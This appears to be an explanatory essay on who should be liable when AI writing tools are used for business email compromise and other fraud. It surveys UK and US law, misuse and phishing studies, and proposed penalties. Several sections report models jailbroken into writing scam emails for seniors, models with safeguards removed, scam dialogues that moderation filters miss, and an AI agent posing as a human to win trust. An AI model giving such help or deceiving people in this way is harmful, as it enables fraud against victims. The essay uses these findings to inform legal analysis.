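# Who should be liable when general-purpose AI writing tools are used for fraud

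## The parties, the kinds of liability and an example case

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks, especially writing fluent text, and that other companies can build into products such as email assistants and customer-service chatbots. Fraudsters use these models too. An impostor who writes to a customer announcing a supplier's new bank details commits a crime, even though the supplier could send the same message, word for word, as routine correspondence. If the customer pays the wrong account, the law has to decide whether the sender, the company that sold the writing tool, or the company that trained the underlying model is liable for the loss.

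This type of fraud, which police call business email compromise, is older than AI writing tools. A criminal poses by email as a supplier, a manager or a lawyer and persuades the target to send money to the wrong account. The US Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints of it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Only investment fraud caused larger losses. Complainants mentioned AI in 135 of those cases, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims see the email but not the tool that produced it. The count also includes cloned voices as well as written text, so it is a poor measure of how much writing tools in particular contribute.

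### From the model to the victim

The developer is the company that trains a general-purpose model and releases it. The deployer builds a product on the model, such as an email assistant, and offers it to customers. (In the EU AI Act, "deployer" means whoever uses an AI system professionally.) The user types the request and uses the text. In fraud cases, the user is usually the fraudster.

The developer and the deployer may be the same company. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) distinguishes between systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call another company's model through a programming interface, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for a particular customer. Hosting can add another party, since a different company may own the computers that run the model.

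How much each company can see depends on its place in this chain. BSA, a trade association of software companies, argues that a developer can describe how it designed and trained its model but generally cannot see how another firm adapts it or how a customer then uses it. BSA has an interest in narrow duties for its members, and its argument is weaker when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because every request then passes through them. The argument is strongest for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's knowledge. These differences also determine who can operate a safeguard, meaning any measure to stop misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, account checks or monitoring of use.

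The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms in July 2026. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, gives the statement's list of actors: data providers, foundation model developers (developers of general-purpose models), application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. For payment fraud, the list also needs the email service that carries the message and may filter it, the bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it.

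Banks matter here, though most discussions of AI leave them out, because they can sometimes stop a transfer after the deception has worked. Wire transfers made up most of the payments in business email compromise in 2025, according to FBI figures reported by CyberScoop. The FBI describes a buyer of property in Missouri who received false instructions in March 2025, apparently from the company handling the sale, to wire over $1.3 million. Investigators had the receiving account frozen. Its owner was the victim of a different scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, already on notice, alerted the sending bank, which recalled the money.

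Over the whole year the FBI's recovery team started 3,900 such requests, covering $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. These cases reached the team in time for a freeze to be worth trying, so the rate for all victims must be lower.

The victim is the last party in the chain and usually has no contract with the developer or the deployer, so a claim against either must rest on law that does not require one. The victim may also have had the last chance to prevent the loss, by calling the supplier on a known number.

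### Fraud and the kinds of liability

Fraud is a deception intended to make a gain or cause a loss. The English *Fraud Act 2006* is a convenient model because it sets out the elements. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause loss to another or expose another to a risk of loss. A representation counts as false if it is misleading or untrue and whoever makes it knows this or is aware of the possibility. Gain and loss cover only money and other property.

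The offence is complete once the fraudster makes the representation with the required intention, whether or not anyone pays. It depends on what a person knew and meant, which is not evident from the text a writing tool produces alone. An AI model cannot be the guilty party. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, supply and use them.

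Legal consequences come in four kinds:

- Criminal liability means that the state prosecutes and punishes. Fraud under the 2006 Act carries up to ten years in prison, though a prison sentence returns no money to the victim.
- Civil damages are what a court orders a defendant to pay when the victim sues and wins.
- Regulatory penalties come from a public agency, which can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, banned Rytr, a company selling an AI writing service, from offering a service for generating customer reviews. Under a new majority, the agency withdrew the ban in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.
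- Duties imposed in advance bind a company before anyone has suffered harm. The EU AI Act is the best-known example. It contains extensive regulatory measures but does not address liability in private law, a gap noted in SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026), so a victim who wants damages must look elsewhere for the claim.

Liability also varies in what the claimant or prosecutor must prove about the defendant's conduct. Fault-based liability requires an intention to deceive, recklessness about whether a statement is true, or negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. It usually applies to defective products, and in England it covers AI only where a manufacturer has built the AI into a physical product, as Whittaker explains. It probably doesn't cover an email assistant sold only as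 software, although the Law Commission, which reviews English law for reform, intends to look at this point.

Secondary liability makes a person liable for someone else's wrong because they helped with it, encouraged it or profited from it. It usually depends on what that person knew. Section 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006* creates a separate offence of making or supplying an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is "designed or adapted" for use in fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. An ordinary email assistant is not designed for fraud, and its seller does not normally intend it to be used that way.

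Under English law, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way an employer is for an employee, because the system is not a legal person and commits no wrong of its own. To hold a company liable for a fraudulent email, the claimant must show a failing in what the company's people did or rely on a rule that imposes liability without fault.

### Who should answer, and by what measure

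There are three main positions on who should be liable. The first is that only the user should be, because the user supplied the lie and intended to deceive. The second is that the deployer should be liable too, because it chose what to sell, set the product's limits and can monitor its customers' accounts. The third is that the developer should be liable, because every product built on its model inherits the model's abilities and safeguards.

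The US government currently supports the user-only position. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it wrote that it would hold to account those who use AI to break the law, and it declined to treat a tool with legitimate uses as unlawful in itself. The White House took the same position in March 2026, when it recommended to Congress that states should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as quoted by Lawfare. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the recommendations would leave general state laws against fraud in place, and so would not protect fraudsters. It is less clear whether they would also stop an ordinary damages claim against a developer, because that depends on what counts as a penalty.

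The original Rytr complaint is a precedent of sorts for holding the deployer liable. It relied on the means and instrumentalities doctrine, under which anyone who gives others the means to deceive the public also breaks consumer protection law. For the developer, the most recent proposal in Congress is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. The victim of a fraudulent email is a third party, and Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

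The Taskforce reads English law as sitting between these positions. Its statement concerns people who did not set out to cause harm, which describes nearly every AI company whose product a fraudster misuses. Freshfields reports that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the tool's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable. The statement is persuasive but not binding, and very few cases on AI liability have reached the courts.

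A liability rule should prevent losses, compensate victims, treat the parties fairly and keep useful tools available, and no single rule does best on every count. Putting the loss on whoever can stop the fraud most cheaply helps prevent it, and that party may be the deployer in one case and a bank in another. Victims are more likely to be compensated if the defendant has money. Fraudsters are often judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay damages or that nobody can find and sue them. In those cases, a rule that holds only the user liable leaves the victim with whatever money a bank managed to freeze.

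Fairness is less clear-cut. A company that took reasonable care can reasonably object to paying for a stranger's crime. But a small firm can also object if it bears the whole loss while a company that ignored plain signs of fraud keeps the subscription fee. Liability could also make useful tools less available. The same assistant can draft both false and genuine notices of new bank details, and a developer facing open-ended liability may refuse harmless requests or withdraw the product. The FTC gave this concern great weight, observing that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses", but it offered no measurement of how much innovation the Rytr order had deterred.

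### The example case

A firm with four employees receives an email in the name of one of its suppliers. The email says that the supplier's bank details have changed. The firm pays its next bill, 60,000, to the new account, and the account belongs to a fraudster's scheme. (The sum is in dollars, pounds or euros, according to the law applied.) The fraudster wrote the email with an email assistant built on a general-purpose model. The facts then vary in four ways:

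- Variant A: the request looks innocent. The user asks for a polite message about new bank details, and nothing in the wording points to fraud.
- Variant B: the user states the fraudulent purpose, and the assistant writes the email anyway.
- Variant C: one account produces 4,000 such emails in the names of many companies. Each request may look harmless by itself, but the account as a whole does not.
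- Variant D: the text comes from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If the fraudster runs it on a private computer, there is no deployer, and the developer sees nothing.

Research on misuse gives some reason to treat these variants separately. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested fourteen models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Innocent-sounding requests raised the average score for usable help by 0.86 on a six-level scale, compared with requests that stated a criminal purpose. Variants A and B differ in the same way. The "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safeguards, produced ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% across all the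 models. This is relevant to variant D. Variant C corresponds to "scaling", the last of the six stages into which the researchers divide a fraud.

Most responses in these tests gave a criminal little help. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tried only simple ways around the safeguards. Writing a short email about bank details is also a far simpler task for a model than the schemes they tested.

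The later sections apply their tests to the four variants and take up these questions in order:

1. What did the writing tool add to the fraud, and would the firm have paid without it?
2. What liability does the user face, in criminal and in civil law?
3. When does the company that sells the writing tool answer for its customers' texts, and what does the Rytr case settle?
4. When does supplying a tool count as helping a fraud?
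5. Does the law on online platforms give AI companies immunity, that is, a defence that bars the claim even where the victim can prove everything else?
6. Can the victim sue the developer for negligence or for a defective product, although the loss is purely financial and a criminal's decision came in between?
7. What must developers do under the EU AI Act before any fraud occurs?
8. Do export controls, which already govern goods with both civilian and military uses, offer a model for general-purpose AI?
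9. How should developer, deployer, user and bank share the 60,000?

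## Working out what the writing tool added to the fraud

A court deciding whether an AI company owes the victim anything must ask whether the company's tool made a difference, a question lawyers call factual causation. Under the usual test in a civil claim, the victim has to show that the loss probably would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If the firm in the example case would have paid the 60,000 on an email that the fraudster wrote unaided, the writing tool did not cause the loss, however careless its seller was. Whether the fraudster's own crime should break the causal link is a separate question, called legal causation.

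In a fraud case the test has two parts: whether the fraudster would have written to this firm without the tool, and whether the firm would still have paid. Both answers depend on what the court assumes was unavailable. If it was only one company's assistant, the fraudster could have used a competitor's, and even with no language models at all, the fraudster would still have had templates and translation software. The comparison is narrower in a negligence claim. The court supposes that the company had taken proper care, for example by refusing the request or closing the account, and asks what the fraudster would have done next.

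A writing tool can contribute to a fraud in four ways:

- Information: the tool teaches the fraudster something about how to run the scheme or avoid detection.
- Wording: the message becomes more fluent or more convincing than the fraudster could have made it.
- Labour: the tool does work that the fraudster would otherwise have had to do or pay for.
- Scale: one person can reach many more targets.

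Cheaper labour and greater scale usually go together, but they affect victims differently. A gang that saves on wages but defrauds the same people as before causes no additional loss. If it uses the savings to write to ten times as many firms, most of those firms would not otherwise have heard from it.

### What the loss figures count

People filed 1,008,597 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion. AI came up in 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The average loss in these cases was about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints. This does not show that AI makes a fraud more lucrative, because $632 million of the $893 million was lost to investment fraud, which is costly with or without AI.

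Like the 1% for business email compromise, the 4.3% may be too low because victims often don't know that AI played a part. The FBI reaches the same conclusion about investment scams. The same seems true of romance fraud, where complaints that mention AI account for about 2% of losses ($19 million of $929 million). *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews, conducted from late 2024 onwards, with 34 insiders of Southeast Asian scam compounds, all of whom described daily use of ChatGPT. The two figures don't cover the same frauds, but a gap this wide suggests that many victims never learn that AI wrote the messages.

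The FBI's loss figure may also be too high. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" whenever it mentions AI, so a complaint about a bogus fund that promised to trade with AI would qualify even if a person had written every message. The FBI also counts the whole loss in each case, including money the victim would have lost without AI.

These totals also combine text, voice and video, with no breakdown by medium. They can't be compared with earlier years because the FBI did not record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024. The statistics show that AI is present in a good deal of fraud, but they can't show how much fraud would disappear without it. Experiments provide better evidence of that.

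### How much the models teach

The AI Security Institute study by Mai and colleagues, published in February 2026, is the most direct test of the information a model gives a criminal. The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on fourteen models. Each scenario had twelve fixed questions, two for each stage of a fraud, and another AI model graded the answers on two six-level scales.

The "actionability" scale measures how ready an answer is for use. Level 1 is a refusal, level 2 is generic information, level 3 is a draft that needs more work, and level 4 is material that a criminal could use immediately. Levels 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out tasks with little supervision. The "information access" scale measures how far an answer goes beyond what a web search would find.

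On actionability, 88.5% of answers fell into the two lowest levels. The answers described earlier as ready to use, 5.6% overall and 22.5% for the two models without safeguards, were rated level 4 or higher. On information access, 67.5% of answers offered nothing beyond basic search results.

The models ranged from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in 2024, to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok-4, both from 2025. As a group, the newer models were no more helpful to criminals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the least ready-to-use help. This is mildly reassuring about safeguards, but it is weak evidence of what current models would do for a more determined user.

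A low score may also mean either that the model could not help or that it refused, because a refusal counts as level 1. A court would want to separate the two. Refusals seem to have limited the scores more than ability did, since the model with the highest predicted score for ready-to-use help was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without its safeguards, which was far from the most capable in the group. The comparison with web search is weaker still, because it relies on experts' judgment of what a search would find rather than on actual searches.

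In the example case, the tool gives the fraudster little useful information. The fraudster needs to know which supplier the firm uses and when a bill is due, and asking the tool for a polite email does not provide either.

### Better wording and cheap personal detail

Phishing experiments show the effect of wording more clearly. Phishing means sending messages disguised as coming from a trusted sender, usually to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient.

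*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 people at a university by sending them emails as part of the university's security training. Some emails were generic, and others used what a web search for the recipient's address had found. People wrote some of each kind, and language models wrote the rest. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 volunteers, recruited mostly around universities. Both studies counted clicks on a link.

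| Type of email | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 3.9% | 12% |
| Targeted, written by AI | 10.0% | 54% |
| Targeted, written by people | 24.2% | 54% |
| Targeted, written by AI with human help | not tested | 56% |

In the larger experiment, generic emails did about as well whether a person or a model wrote them, so fluent wording alone added nothing measurable. Personal detail did have an effect, and tailored AI emails drew about two and a half times as many clicks as generic ones. Emails that people tailored by hand still did far better than the AI ones.

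AI matched human experts in the smaller experiment, but each of the four groups had only about 25 people, so the match is less exact than the two identical percentages suggest. The two studies also used different methods. Heiding and colleagues used commercial models and a search tool that kept looking until it had enough good material, usually after two to five sources. Their volunteers had also supplied their affiliation and field of work, which made the right person easier to find. Czybik and colleagues started with only an email address, used models run on their own computers, and stopped at the first five search results, whatever they contained. They regard their figure as a lower bound for what an attacker could achieve.

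AI did not clearly beat a skilled person who tailored a message to one target in either experiment. Its advantage is its low cost, which Czybik and colleagues put at about $0.03 per tailored email. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, though this estimate comes from an economic model rather than data from real criminals.

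A third experiment concerns older people, who lose more to online fraud than any other age group in the FBI's figures. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The result shows that AI-written phishing can deceive people, but there were no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't measure what AI added. The researchers also asked six models for scam messages aimed at seniors, and four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more types of request. This finding may help a defendant, because a fraudster whom one tool refuses may well get the text from another.

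Real criminals may not yet be making much use of the personal detail that AI makes easy to add. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with a sample of 6,000 real ones from a widely used anti-phishing blocklist. Only 8.6% of the real spear-phishing emails met the test for personalisation, while the AI-written ones usually did. The researchers acknowledge that some of the real emails from 2023 onwards may be partly AI-written. A victim with only one email is unlikely to be able to tell whether AI helped write it if specialists with thousands can't.

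### Long conversations

Some frauds take weeks of conversation rather than a single email. In the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, a worker befriends the victim online, builds trust and then hands the victim over to a senior colleague, who sells a fake investment. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked only on the first two stages, which consist of scripted text conversation.

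A language model can do most of this work. The insiders described routine use of models for polishing drafts, translating, and drafting replies from the chat history. None reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people. The main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. At the time of the interviews, then, the tools mostly made existing workers more productive and let them write in languages they did not speak.

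To find out whether a model could replace the workers, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat for seven days with two partners, a person and an AI agent posing as one. The volunteers believed both were human, and they reported more trust in the AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI agent's request, compared with 18% for the person's.

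With 22 volunteers, that is about ten people against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some of the difference may come from the apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and a professional scammer would probably have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money. The experiment makes it plausible that AI can match a human operator at building trust, but it does not measure how often victims would pay.

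Much larger experiments support the general finding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI models changed people's opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than champion debaters did. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and professional fundraisers by 6.6%.

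For causation, it matters that this advantage came from the volume of text, which is closer to cheap labour than to any special skill with words. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

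These tests involved honest causes and small stakes. The effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, though a fraudster needs the victim's trust only until the payment goes through.

### How little information and better results fit together

These results need not conflict with those of Mai and colleagues, who found that models gave criminals little help. Mai and colleagues measured what the criminal gets from the model, whereas the conversation experiments measured the effect on the person at the other end. A scam compound already has playbooks, scripts and trainers. It still needs many hours of attentive conversation in good English or Spanish, which a model can supply without teaching anyone about fraud.

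Refusals also affect the comparison. Many of the questions that Mai and colleagues asked were openly criminal or technical, and such questions trigger safeguards. Requests to sound warm, translate a message or argue for a charity contain nothing that would trigger them. A defendant would therefore be wrong to cite the low scores as proof that writing tools contribute nothing to fraud, as would a claimant who cited the 46% as proof that a tool contributed to a particular loss.

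The conversation experiments apply only partly to a false invoice. The firm in the example case received one short email, so an advantage that depends on long and rapid replies could have helped the fraudster only a little. It would have mattered more if the firm had replied with questions and the fraudster had used the assistant to answer them.

### Text that looks harmless to a filter

Gressel and colleagues also tested three moderation tools, which AI companies offer developers for screening text, on 250 romance-scam dialogues the researchers had generated. The dialogues covered the stages before anyone asks for money, and experts checked a sample for realism. The tools correctly identified none of them. One tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but always for the wrong reason, such as classifying a joke as harassment.

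The tools did not fail on every type of scam. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of dialogues in which the scammer posed as a tax official and 75.6% of those about fake overpayments. Those scams contain threats and demands for money, which a friendly chat does not. The tools also examined each message separately, so they could not detect where the conversation was heading.

A good language model can do better with ordinary phishing. When Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, it detected 97.25% of the phishing emails with no false alarms. This seems at odds with Heiding and Lermen's view that content alone cannot generally reveal a sender's intention, because a fraudulent and a genuine message may be identical. Both can be true, since many phishing emails are easy to recognise and some, such as the notice of new bank details, are not. A writing tool receives only a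 request for a routine business letter, whereas the email service that delivers the letter can at least check whether it comes from the supplier's usual address.

### What one email can prove

The experiments allow a rough calculation. Let *p₁* be the success rate of a fraud with the tool and *p₀* the rate without it. The share of successful frauds that depended on the tool is then

(*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*

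This assumes that anyone who falls for the weaker message would also fall for the stronger one. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, 10.0% clicked on tailored AI emails and 3.9% on generic ones, so the share is 6.1 divided by 10.0, or 61%. Because that is more than half, a victim could say on these figures that the tool probably made the difference.

But the result depends on what the fraudster would have done otherwise. If the alternative was an email tailored by hand, *p₀* is 24.2% and the tool made success less likely. If the fraudster used the tool only to write a generic email, both rates are 3.9% and the share is zero. The proportions may also be different for payments, because the experiments counted clicks. Statistics can therefore help answer the question, but evidence about the particular fraudster is also needed.

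A victim usually can't tell from a single email whether AI wrote it or whether the fraudster could have written it alone. The records of the fraudster's account are more useful. They may show that the fraudster could not write the victim's language, asked for replies to each of the firm's questions, or made thousands of similar requests in a week. The deployer usually holds these records, and sometimes the developer does, so a victim will often need a court order or a police investigation to obtain them.

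Applied to the example case, this gives different answers for the four variants.

In variant A, where the request looks innocent, the tool contributed a few polite sentences. Most people who write English could have written them in minutes, so the claim would probably fail on factual causation unless the records showed that this user could not have.

Variant B is no stronger on this point. The user stated a fraudulent purpose, which bears on what the company could have known but did not make the email more effective. If the tool had refused, the fraudster would probably have written the email unaided or tried another tool.

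The tool's contribution is most likely to be provable in Variant C. If tailoring an email by hand takes ten minutes, 4,000 of them take 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. A model can produce them for $120, at $0.03 each. If the fraudster would have written only 400 by hand and picked the recipients at random from the same 4,000 targets, the firm would have had a one in ten chance of receiving one, so it probably wouldn't have. The argument is weaker if the 4,000 emails differed only in the names, because ordinary mail-merge software could have produced them.

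The tool may contribute just as much in Variant D. Czybik and colleagues produced their AI-written tailored emails with models on their own computers, which leaves no records with any AI company. Unless the police find the fraudster's machine, the victim has little evidence of that contribution. The developer can also argue that other open-weight models would have worked just as well.

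## Liability of the person who commits the fraud

The user clearly caused the loss, though it may be hard to prove that the writing tool made a difference. Without the fraudster, the firm in the example case would have received no email and kept its 60,000. The fraudster is criminally liable in all four variants and also owes the firm its money under civil law. The dispute is over whether anyone else should also be liable, and those who hold the user-only position say no.

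### The offence is the same whoever wrote the words

In the United States the main offence is wire fraud, which section 1343 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* defines. The prosecution has to prove:

- a scheme to defraud, or to obtain money or property by false pretences, representations or promises;
- a transmission by wire, radio or television in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes an email that crosses a state line or a national border;
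- that the defendant sent the message, or caused someone or something else to send it, for the purpose of carrying out the scheme.

In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must be material, meaning capable of influencing the victim's decision. A false notice of new bank details plainly meets that requirement.

None of these elements depends on who wrote the text. The statute covers "any writings", so a fraudster who copies an old template, hires a translator or asks a language model for the text commits the same offence. It also covers someone who causes a transmission, so a fraudster who has an AI agent send the emails is still liable. The offence is complete even if the firm never pays.

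English law leads to the same result. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, the fraudster makes a false representation by emailing the firm that the supplier's bank details have changed. The section requires dishonesty, knowledge and intention from the person who makes the representation, whoever drafted it.

The firm can also sue the fraudster for damages, in England for the tort of deceit and in the United States for common-law fraud. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The firm would win easily, even though its loss is purely financial. A US criminal court must also normally order a convicted fraudster to repay the victim, so the firm may not need to sue. On paper, the law already gives the victim a full remedy against the fraudster.

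### The argument for stopping at the user

Only the user intends the firm to lose money. In variant A, where the request looks innocent, only the user knows that the account does not belong to the supplier and that the text is therefore false. The company selling the assistant has no practical way to check who owns the account. The user also chooses to send the email, which harms nobody until it is sent.

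The point about knowledge is weaker in variants B and C. A user who states a fraudulent purpose puts it in the company's own records, and an account that writes 4,000 emails in the names of many companies leaves a pattern in those records. In both variants, the user still intends the fraud and chooses to send the messages.

A trafficked worker in a scam compound who uses an AI writing tool under threat may have a defence of duress. The blame then lies with the organisers, who may never have used the tool themselves. A rule that makes only users liable must therefore define "user" to include the organisers.

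*Operational Responsibility in AI Governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, gives the fullest academic defence of a related position, a "user-centric liability framework". It draws on tort law, agency law and the philosophy of technology to argue that AI is an instrument, and that its users rather than its creators should be responsible for its output. Chen expects this framework to make it clear to the public who is responsible, keep people answerable for decisions they make with AI, and make those who benefit from AI bear the consequences of using it.

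But Chen's "user" is whoever operates or deploys an AI system, which could include a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Chen also accepts that developers have obligations, and calls the framework "distributed yet centered". The framework supports making the user primarily, but not solely, responsible. The clear line of responsibility it promises is also little help to a victim if it leads to a person nobody can find.

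A simpler version of the argument, from a contribution to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI and Copyright Law*, is that copyright law has never held photocopiers, musical instruments or word processors liable for misuse. That is true, but no tool can be liable for anything. The question is whether the company behind it should be, and copyright owners have sued the makers of copying technology. A word processor's maker also doesn't usually see what its customers type, unlike a company that runs an AI assistant on its own computers.

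These arguments show that the fraudster is the most blameworthy party and should bear the loss first, but they don't rule out liability for others. Civil law often holds a careless party responsible alongside a deliberate wrongdoer, and English criminal law has a separate offence of supplying articles for fraud. Anyone who thinks only the user should be liable has to argue that extending liability to AI companies would do more harm than good.

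### Proposals for heavier sentences

Several members of Congress want to punish fraudsters more heavily when they use AI. In March 2026 two senators introduced the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, which would create an offence of using a "digital impersonation" of a real or imaginary person to defraud someone. The maximum sentence would be three years. The Office of Rep. Buchanan, in *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear That If You Use AI*, presents the bill as closing a gap in the law.

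The new offence would fill only a narrow gap, because the wire fraud law already covers pictures and sounds as well as writing, and carries up to 20 years in prison. The offence applies only to "visual or audio" depictions, so it would not cover the email in the example case. The bill's enforcement provisions are more useful. It would apply expressly to conduct abroad, let the FTC act against impersonators, and direct the agency to list the ten foreign countries where most of these frauds originate. The FTC could then seek agreements with those countries' police. The court would also have to order forfeiture of the proceeds, though to the United States rather than directly to the victim.

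*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would add a separate penalty to the existing offences for fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". Its wording for wire fraud comes from the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025). The draft is wide-ranging and would also freeze some state laws on AI.

| | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine for an individual | Covers a written email |
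|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud now | 20 years | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if higher | Yes |
| Wire fraud now, if it affects a financial institution or involves disaster benefits | 30 years | $1 million, or twice the gain or loss if higher | Yes |
| AI-assisted wire fraud under the draft | 20 years | $1 million, or twice the gain or loss if higher | Yes |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | 3 years | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if higher | No |

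(The $250,000 limit and the alternative based on gain or loss come from the general rules on federal fines.)

Public descriptions of these penalties are misleading. The earlier bill would set a 20-year maximum sentence for AI-assisted wire fraud, which is the same as the current maximum, although the Office of Rep. Lieu, in *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), announced that the bill would raise the ceiling on prison time. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the draft would double fines for several offences when the offender uses AI. For AI-assisted wire fraud, the draft would quadruple the ordinary fine, from $250,000 to $1 million. The doubling from $1 million to $2 million applies to wire fraud involving financial institutions or disaster benefits, with or without AI.

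Even that increase matters only for smaller schemes. Courts can already fine a fraudster twice the gain, which is over $1 million for anyone who took more than $500,000. The draft may also unintentionally lower the maximum sentence for AI-assisted fraud that affects a bank. The defence could argue that the specific AI clause, with its 20-year limit, applies instead of the general clause, with its 30-year limit.

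The draft does not distinguish between uses of AI that made the fraud worse and uses that made no difference. A fraudster who had a model correct the grammar of one email would face the same higher limit as one who used it to write 4,000. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the fraudster used AI, which is difficult with only the email as evidence. AI most plausibly makes fraud worse by increasing its scale, and the federal sentencing guidelines already recommend longer sentences as total loss and the number of victims rise.

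None of these proposals is law. The AI Fraud Accountability Act and the AI Fraud Deterrence Act had been introduced but had not advanced further by 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The sponsors of the Great American AI Act released a draft for comment in June without introducing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

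In July the draft bill's lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, introduced a separate bill on the most advanced models, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) mentions audits and incident reports in the new bill but no fraud penalties, so the draft's fraud section may have lost its best chance of passing.

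A mandatory minimum sentence would have more effect than a higher maximum, because judges could not go below it. The Trump administration asked Congress for such minimums in October 2026, but only for fraud on federal benefits programmes (Talcott, 2026, *Trump administration presses Congress for anti-fraud legislation*). They would not cover a false invoice sent to a private firm.

### What a heavier sentence adds when few are caught

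A longer sentence can deter only those who think they might be caught. Articles on cybercrime often say that the authorities catch under 0.05% of offenders. The figure goes back to *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), by the Washington think tank Third Way, and spread through the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2020*. Third Way compared US enforcement actions, mainly arrests, with complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and found a rate of about 0.3%. Since many victims never report the crime, it suggested that the true rate might be closer to 0.05%.

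The figure is therefore a rough estimate of arrests per incident, for all kinds of cybercrime, from before fraudsters had modern language models. The share of offenders who get caught must be higher, because one person can be behind hundreds of incidents. If each incident carried an independent 0.3% risk of arrest, someone responsible for 100 incidents would have about a 26% chance of being arrested at least once. At 0.05%, the chance would be about 5%.

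Even so, a higher fine has little effect. At a 0.3% risk, raising the maximum from $250,000 to $1 million raises the expected fine for one fraud from $750 to $3,000, even if the court always imposes the maximum and the fraudster can pay it. The fraud in the example case brings in $60,000. Doubling the risk of arrest would add as much expected prison time as doubling every sentence, and it would probably deter more. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does.

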